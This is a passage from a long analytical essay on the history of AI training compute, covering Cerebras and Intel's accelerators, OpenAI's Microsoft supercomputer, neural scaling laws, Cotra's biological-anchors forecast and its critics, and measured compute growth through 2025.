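Rocki and colleagues showed something more limited. They used the machine to solve a system of equations on a grid of about 550 million points, the kind engineers use to simulate flowing gas. It ran at 0.86 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a third of its peak. That fraction is high for this kind of problem, as the leading supercomputers reach only 0.5–3.1% of their peak on a comparable test. But most of the ten researchers worked for Cerebras, and the problem suited the wafer unusually well because it uses each number in the matrix only once. Training a large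 neural network reuses numbers many times, and GPUs already reach 30–50% of their peak on that task.

The test also shows a peak of about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to about 20 V100s, from a chip 57 times as large. Much of the wafer's area went to memory. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists the wafer's cost as more than $2 million. At the launch price of NVIDIA's V100 server, the same peak speed would have cost under $400,000. Higher utilisation alone could not have closed that fivefold gap, because if a GPU runs at a third of its peak, a chip running at its full peak gains only a factor of three. To justify the wafer's price, skipping multiplications by zero had to work, or the buyer had to value finishing quickly more than cheap computation.

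The wafer's memory was also a problem, at only 18 gigabytes. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, so the wafer could hold a model of about 1.1 billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, already had 1.5 billion. Developers with GPUs split large models across many chips. To train a model that large, Cerebras would have to move data on and off the wafer, which it had set out to avoid.

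The second version, in 2021, had about 2.2 times the cores, memory and bandwidth of the first. That is an increase of about 1.5 times a year over two years, close to the rate at which NVIDIA's 16-bit speeds grew from the V100 to the H100. The unusual design that Sutskever had rated far ahead of Google's therefore improved by much less than tenfold a year after its first version.

### Nervana and NVIDIA's lead

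Intel failed with a more conventional design than Cerebras's, despite having more money. In August 2016, it bought Nervana Systems, a start-up designing a chip for neural networks, for a reported $350 million or more. That November, Intel promised to increase deep learning performance a hundredfold before the end of the decade, which meant multiplying it by roughly three to four each year. It did not launch a commercial version of Nervana's training chip until November 2019. A month later, it bought Habana Labs, an Israeli company with a competing design, for about $2 billion. It stopped developing Nervana's design in early 2020.

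Timing explains part of this. Intel bought Nervana when the P100 was NVIDIA's best chip. Nine months later, the V100 was six times faster and included matrix circuits, so GPUs now had the main advantage of a specialised design. Dally said that complex instructions made GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while keeping them programmable. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the energy figures support his claim, at least for large matrix multiplications.

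Software also helped NVIDIA. In 2020, the company called its CUDA software the platform of choice for researchers developing new deep learning algorithms. Outsiders' experience with Cerebras makes that claim more plausible. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) describes trying to run a general scientific calculation on the first Cerebras machine and compare it with four V100s. At the time, users mostly had to control the machine through high-level machine-learning tools, so the researchers wrote their calculation in TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. A laboratory with an unusual idea could have tried it on a GPU with tools it already knew.

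The same researchers found only a handful of Cerebras machines open to the public, which made the design hard to explore. By contrast, every large cloud company offered GPUs. Scarcity and weak software reinforce each other, since few people write programs for a machine they can't use, and a lack of programs discourages buyers. Neither problem shows that NVIDIA's chips would have lost on equal terms. The price comparison suggests that the V100 was the better purchase for most training.

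### From owning chips to renting a supercomputer

In 2017, OpenAI wanted to buy thousands of GPUs and then control a chip company. By June 2018, it was instead renting 256 P100 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores in Google's cloud to train its program for five-against-five Dota 2. Renting let OpenAI run the large experiments that Sutskever had asked for, but part of its budget went to Google, the rival its founders most feared.

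On 22 July 2019, four months after OpenAI created its for-profit company, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. The two companies agreed on four main points:

- Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
- OpenAI would move its services to Azure.
- They would jointly develop new supercomputing technology for Azure.
- OpenAI would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

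OpenAI's supply of computing was far more certain than in 2016, when Microsoft had offered it a discount under a deal that either side could cancel at any time. It no longer had to find the money for a data centre before starting a large experiment. In return, it gave up renting from whichever company had the best chips, which ruled out large runs on Google's TPUs.

Microsoft got a customer likely to spend much of the investment on Azure. It also got an early claim on OpenAI's products and gained practice in building very large machines for AI, which it could then rent to others. The agreement went much further than the promotion of Azure that Musk had objected to in 2016.

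In May 2020, Microsoft described a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said the machine would rank among the five fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers. Microsoft did not name the type of GPU, but OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-3 on V100s in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

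Neither company published how long the whole machine would have needed for GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but one can estimate it. This is arithmetic and assumes that all 10,000 GPUs were V100s running at a third of their peak:

10,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 1/3 ≈ 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

3 × 10^23 ÷ (4.2 × 10^17) ≈ 720,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.

At 20% utilisation it would have taken about 14 days. The real run may have taken longer, because it used only part of the cluster. Still, 8.3 days falls within the 7 to 10 days that Sutskever had thought typical of breakthroughs. OpenAI's 600 GPUs in 2017, at an assumed 10^13 FLOP/s each and the same utilisation as in the 8.3-day estimate, would have needed almost five years.

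OpenAI's access to computation therefore grew quickly even though the chips did not improve quickly. Peak speed rose about 210-fold, or 6.5 times a year, from 600 GPUs in July 2017 to Microsoft's machine in May 2020. More than half of that growth, measured in doublings, came from having 17 times as many chips. The rest came from the V100, which NVIDIA had announced before Sutskever made his forecast.

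At the launch price of NVIDIA's servers, 10,000 V100s would have cost about $186 million, excluding the building, the extra CPUs and electricity. Microsoft presumably paid less, but donors had given OpenAI only about $135 million in total. Since the hardware improved much more slowly than Sutskever had expected, most of the increase in computing power had to be bought with a partner's money.

### OpenAI returns to Cerebras

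Cerebras survived on work other than training the largest models. *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* (Renbarger and Dotan, 2026) reports that its early customers included Argonne National Laboratory and the drug company GSK, and that it later came to rely on G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. That reliance was one reason its first attempt to list its shares, in 2024, failed.

Demand then grew for running models, where the wafer's bandwidth is more useful. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every weight. A model with 1 billion 16-bit weights fills 2 gigabytes, so a V100 with 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth can produce at most 450 tokens a second for a single user. Serving many users together lets the GPU reuse each weight but does not make any one reply faster. The wafer has 10,000 times the V100's memory bandwidth, so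 bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck. In 2019, Cerebras had presented its chip mainly as a way to shorten training, and had named OpenAI among the companies that complained about training times.

In late 2025 OpenAI, by then free to use suppliers other than Microsoft, reached an agreement with Cerebras. The companies announced in January 2026 that it covered 750 megawatts of computing capacity, to be installed in stages through 2028. Rocki and colleagues put the power of Cerebras's first system at 20 kilowatts, and at that rate 750 megawatts would run 37,500 such systems. Newer systems differ, so this only indicates the scale.

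Renbarger and Dotan report that OpenAI will buy billions of dollars of capacity from Cerebras over several years and eventually receive 11% of the company. On 14 May 2026, Cerebras listed its shares at $185 and raised $5.55 billion. The shares closed that day at $311, which valued the company at $95 billion. Altman's holding was worth about $27.6 million and Brockman's about $24 million. OpenAI did not get the exclusive access that Sutskever had wanted in 2017, since Amazon is also a large customer.

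## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and biological anchors

Microsoft's 10,000-GPU machine could have trained GPT-3 in about eight days, but anyone planning such an expensive run would want to know how good the model would be. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers learned to predict one measure of quality, the model's error, fairly well. They trained a series of small models, fitted a formula to their errors, and extended it to larger models. Forecasters could then work backward from a target error to estimate some requirements using experiments with working systems, whereas Moravec had needed a comparison with the brain.

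### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition at Baidu Research. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. For each portion, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on separate data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Once there was enough data to do better than guessing, the results in all four fields followed a power law:

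error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the model, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. Most earlier theory predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were closer to zero, so extra data helped less than expected. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

| Task | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
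| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |

Better designs lowered the error at every size but hardly changed β. If that were true in general, a forecaster could extend the curve without knowing how future networks would be designed. The curve must flatten eventually, because some examples have wrong labels and some text is unpredictable, but Hestness and colleagues had not seen it flatten on any real task.

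In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used these curves to project hardware needs. They took target error rates from experts and earlier studies, and calculated how much data and how large a model each target required. They then estimated how long one pass through the data would take on a single chip similar to a V100. The final column below gives the FLOP for that pass, calculated from the estimated time and the 1.25 × 10^13 FLOP/s they assumed the chip would achieve.

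| Task | Error now → target | More data | Larger model | Parameters | One pass on one chip | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 → 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 85 years | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| Next character | 1.30 → 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Translation | 28% → 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years | 1.7 × 10^22 |
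| Speech | 9.5% → 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 0.73 billion | 93 days | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Images | 19.4% → 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 0.73 billion | 84 days | 9 × 10^19 |

They also worked out how to make training the next-word model practical. A more efficient version of the network, spread over 2,048 chips, could finish one pass through the training data in 7.2 days. Utilisation of the chips would be only 14.5%, partly because each copy of the model needed about 114 gigabytes of memory and each chip had 32.

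OpenAI described GPT-3 the following year. It had more parameters than any model in the table, and training it took about nine times the computation projected for the next-word model. Hestness and colleagues were therefore right that language would need models on this scale. But they had counted operations for recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, whereas GPT-3 was a transformer. Their projection also did not cover general AI, because its targets were error rates on single tasks.

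### Kaplan's formulas and GPT-3

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted similar curves to transformers. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

They measured each model's loss, which for a language model depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), in units called nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in six would have a loss of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. Each of the following formulas applies when only the quantity in it limits the model:

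L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076, for N parameters

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095, for D tokens of data

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050, for C petaflop/s-days of well-allocated computation

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Using ten times as much computation lowers it by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. For a given number of parameters, the network's depth and width have little effect on the loss.

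Kaplan and colleagues estimated computation with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. That is 630,000 times as much as AlexNet, and between five and six times a childhood on Moravec's estimate of the brain.

Turning the last formula around gives the computation needed for any target loss:

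C = 3.1 × 10^8 × L^(−20)

If someone knew the loss at which a language model becomes generally capable, they could calculate R from it. But the exponent of 20 makes R very sensitive to the target loss, and lowering the target by 10% multiplies the computation by about eight.

The formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, the predicted loss would be lower than the data could support. They expected their laws to fail by that point, which they estimated to within a factor of ten and described as many orders of magnitude away. A few months later, GPT-3 was trained with more than a third of that computation.

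### How to divide the budget

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. For ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for the same tenfold increase.

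Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. The easiest to follow compares models of different sizes trained on the same compute budget. Larger models can process less data on that budget, so a model that is too large learns from too few examples, while one that is too small lacks capacity. The lowest loss is at a size in between. They found this size for nine budgets and fitted a line through the results. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.49, where C is compute, compared with C^0.73 in Kaplan's work.

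The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which developers usually reduce gradually during a run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at that point for the lowest possible loss, so these figures understated how well shorter runs with their own schedules could perform. Many of the models Kaplan's group trained were also much smaller than the other group's.

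Hoffmann's group also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

Hoffmann et al. tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, a model four times larger. In the table, training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

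| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla is strong evidence for the new split, but it was the only direct test at that scale. The stated precision of the fit is less convincing. The loss formula gives an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size, while another of the three methods gives 0.488 to 0.502. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data, challenged those intervals.

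The revision raised R considerably for anyone who starts from the size of a model. It implied that a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens with 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times what GPT-3 received. If data must grow in proportion to parameters, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the computation. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run.

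### Loss and ability

Scaling laws predict loss, but the relation between loss and useful abilities is much less regular. Gopher used 60–80% more computation than GPT-3, depending on the counting method. By Kaplan's formula, this should lower the loss by 2–3%, but Gopher scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. The models also learned from different data, so computation does not explain the whole difference. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on MMLU overall but lower in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

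People predicted these scores poorly too. On average, 73 experienced forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth progress in loss could conceal sudden changes in what models can do. They compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but does not show which technologies people will invent. Researchers could use a scaling law to estimate the computation needed to reach a given loss, but they still had to decide what loss or model size would be enough for general AI. In 2020, two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to answer that question by returning to comparisons with the brain.

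### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) looked for the FLOP/s sufficient to do what a brain does, given the right software. His main calculation counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If responding to a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is

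(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He compared this with three other approaches. One extended Moravec's method to artificial networks that do similar work to parts of the visual cortex, and another used the communication estimate from AI Impacts. The third used physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

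Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed below 10%. His central range includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, so twenty years of neuroscience had not changed the estimate much, though it had produced better reasons to doubt the very high emulation figures.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She expressed each anchor as a broad probability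 distribution, and the table gives rough central values.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs by adulthood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 10^33 | 30% |
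| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback is slow | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since they evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. They start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which she multiplied by ten because she expected artificial systems to be less efficient. She assumed a few hundred trillion parameters and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. She then multiplied by the "horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network's weights helped, so the computation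 required grows in proportion to the horizon. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, but running a company might not give any for years.

Hoffmann's later rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a similar figure for the shortest horizon. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would take 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP.

The evolution anchor comes from a calculation like Shulman and Bostrom's, and its result is near the bottom of their range.

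To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra made three further assumptions:

- The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and eventually level off.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP.

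The model then calculated, for each future year, the probability that the affordable computation would exceed the requirement. Under these assumptions, effective compute, which includes the gain from algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Growth slows further once spending reaches its limit, which at that rate happens around 2040.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022, she moved it to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had come to think that AI could be transformative by automating research, and that training with short horizons might be enough for that.

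### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that the method was unsound. Evolution and engineers reach their results by different routes, so he saw no reason why the computation used by one should predict the computation needed by the other. He parodied the method with a forecaster who notes that the brain runs on 20 watts and concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050.

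The parody is a fair objection to the evolution anchor but a weaker one to the neural-network anchors, because computation, unlike a 20-watt power supply, affects how well a network learns. Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to the central step, since nobody had shown that a network needs as many parameters as its designers infer from a brain.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the framework to set bounds on when transformative AI would arrive, not to pinpoint the date. Like the emulation figures, such a bound is useful for arguing against anyone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. But people quoted the median, and being able to set a bound doesn't justify relying on the median.

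Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks events have mostly supported Cotra's premises, because AI has improved through larger training runs and at a fairly predictable rate. He says the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, because Yudkowsky's argument required only that either deep learning or something new succeed early.

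*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers that the change did happen, in the form of test-time compute. Models now generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so extra computation while running a model can partly replace extra training. The post cites as evidence that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations were about a hundredfold apart. A commenter there replies that this gain is real but limited, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

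The post's more general objection is to averaging the anchors. A chain of rough guesses can give a good answer if each is within a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses together would typically be off by a factor of about 4.6. But one wildly wrong guess spoils the result, and adding other guesses based on the same faulty reasoning does not fix it. The post's example is the evolution anchor, where tiny worms called nematodes account for over 90% of the computation, although the amount of computation they do has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind.

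Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extremes cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The evolution anchor therefore has little effect on the median, but this also means that the elaborate mixture added little beyond a single guess.

A comment on the same post claims that an institution can always commission a long report with a conclusion it won't find shocking. The evidence for this is thin. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge recalled that Cotra's was the foundation's only report with a median of about 30 years.

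### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to Cotra's model, which moved its median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs with later data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer and had badly underestimated how much algorithms would improve.

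| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

This looks like a vindication of the method once someone has corrected one input, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each of the neural-network requirements, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming constant growth. (Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow.)

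| Requirement with 2020 methods | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2032 | 2026 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2037 | 2029 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |

At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement R moves the date by only three years. A plausible date is therefore very weak evidence that the anchors were right, because almost any requirement in this range would have produced one.

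The horizon lengths are also hard to check. Alexander compares them with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. By his reading, models have gone far beyond tasks that take seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day without being AGI, which rules out the short horizon. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback needed in training, not the length of the finished task. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token and can now do some tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training goes further than she expected in 2020. The evidence is mixed, however, because developers also train them on longer tasks.

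Some critics had identified the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that its forecast for algorithms depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress instead of probability distributions, which he thought made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

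### How fast the requirement falls

Better methods lower R. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher without using more computation. It is hard to estimate how quickly better methods will lower R for a system nobody has built.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. She also used a colleague's summary of Grace's study of six other areas of computing, in which the computation needed halved every 13 to 36 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because nobody could measure progress on it directly, whereas thousands of researchers had worked directly on image classification.

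That adjustment explains only about 30% of her error on algorithms. Even the original 1.7 was far below Epoch AI's 3.0, so most of the error came from treating AlexNet's task as typical. Alexander suggests that researchers had already found the easy improvements on that task, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a requirement of 10^33 FLOP would be met in about 2032 at the slow end of that range and 2027 at the fast end.

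Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could explain less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. This conflicts with the Baidu finding that a new design lowers the curve without making it steeper. It also means part of the measured "algorithmic" progress depended on spending more, so if spending stopped growing, R would probably fall more slowly too.

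## 2021 to 2026: the projections against the record

Algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed, but the computation used in the largest training runs soon grew more slowly than the rate OpenAI had measured in 2018. In early 2021, Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart. The trend appeared to have ended around when OpenAI published it.

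### The stall after AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the computation used by the largest runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one in the next three years. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much computation, so the largest runs were growing more slowly than they had before 2012.

Lyzhov estimated that a training run that returned to the trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's computation and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. The gap may have been much larger, because starting from AlphaGo Zero and doubling every 3.4 months until April 2021 gives about 2,700 times GPT-3's computation. Lyzhov doesn't show the calculation behind the figure of 100, which could come from a fitted line that passes well below AlphaGo Zero. At Lyzhov's price for GPT-3, $5–12 million, a run 2,700 times larger would have cost $13–32 billion,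 a range that includes the $20 billion Carey had taken as the most a company would pay.

Uncertainty about the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, could have hidden the stall. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would have kept the trend roughly on track. It assumed that each of 600 agents used 16 TPUs for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's announcement, because most of the agents had trained one after another. Lyzhov used a later DeepMind paper to get 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with four-chip boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, or about 18 months of growth on OpenAI's trend.

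Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons why large runs may have grown more slowly after 2016:

- A worldwide chip shortage began in 2020. In Germany and Austria, GPUs sold for up to three times their list price in 2021.
- Splitting a very large model across many chips took specialised engineers, and a mistake could spoil an expensive run.
- Budgets were limited. OpenAI had received $500 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, which had to pay for all its experiments if it had no other computing budget.
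- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The shortage started too late to explain 2018 and 2019, and limited budgets fit the timing better. One estimate put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $35 million, while GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million at cloud prices. DeepMind seems to have paid for an exceptional experiment, and for several years nobody wanted to spend ten times as much on another.

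### From 3.4 months to 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.8 months. At that rate, compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, compared with 11.5-fold for a doubling time of 3.4 months. The table shows how the estimate changes with the systems and period included.

| Fit | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
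|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 15 | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Larger dataset | 31 | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months |
| Later years only | 62 | December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months |
| Both periods together | 93 | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months |

Adding systems accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.3-month difference, and the longer period accounts for the rest. Each half of the decade, fitted separately, has a shorter doubling time than the whole, so slower growth alone does not explain the change. The doubling time for the whole decade can be longer because the line fitted to the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line fitted to the second begins at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower.

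The AlphaGo programs probably explain part of that drop. OpenAI happened to measure the trend when these programs had the greatest effect on its slope, because they came near the end of the first period. They are near the middle of the ten-year fit, where they hardly affect the slope.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero make growth look faster before 2018, but they make it look slower when a line is fitted only to the record-setting runs after 2016, because they come at the start of that line. With both included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in Sevilla and colleagues' table, though their text gives about a year. Without them, it is 7.5 months, and the line fits the remaining systems much better.

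Sevilla and colleagues proposed a separate trend for the largest models, with training compute doubling every 9.9 months. They warned that this slow rate might be noise, and it turned out to be a poor forecast. Their line for large models reached about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extended to mid-2025, it gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35 times less than the largest run that outsiders have estimated. Doubling every 5.7 months from the same starting point gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about four times too low. Extrapolating the stall would also have been wrong, although by much less than extrapolating the boom before it.

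### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the reported fivefold. Higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the doublings, so developers still depend on someone to fund each increase, as they did in 2018.

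Some of the spending has paid for longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training, and thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by using more chips, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computation used in the largest runs. At that rate, the largest run takes up a growing share of the world's chips each year unless it also takes longer.

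Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used the most computation of any known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is a billion times as much as AlexNet used. The next table uses only the first and last system in each period, so readers can check the result without fitting a line.

| From | To | Months | Growth | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 61 | 320,000 times | 3.3 |
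| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 2 times | 32 |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 62 | 1,600 times | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 93 | 3,100 times | 8.0 |
| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 154 | 1 billion times | 5.2 |

The doubling time for the whole period, measured from AlexNet, is fairly robust. It stays between 4.9 and 5.4 months even if the Grok 4 estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

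If the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, they would have doubled about 27 more times by July 2025 and reached

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP,

about 55,000 times Grok 4's computation. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by the same company, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 GPUs. At a third of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days, but it would need around 1,800 years to perform 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

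The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.2 months compounds into a large gap over 13 years. Sevilla and colleagues' interval for the doubling time in OpenAI's period ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extrapolating from AlexNet at those rates gives between 1.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^34 FLOP for July 2025. The actual figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be useful for planning.

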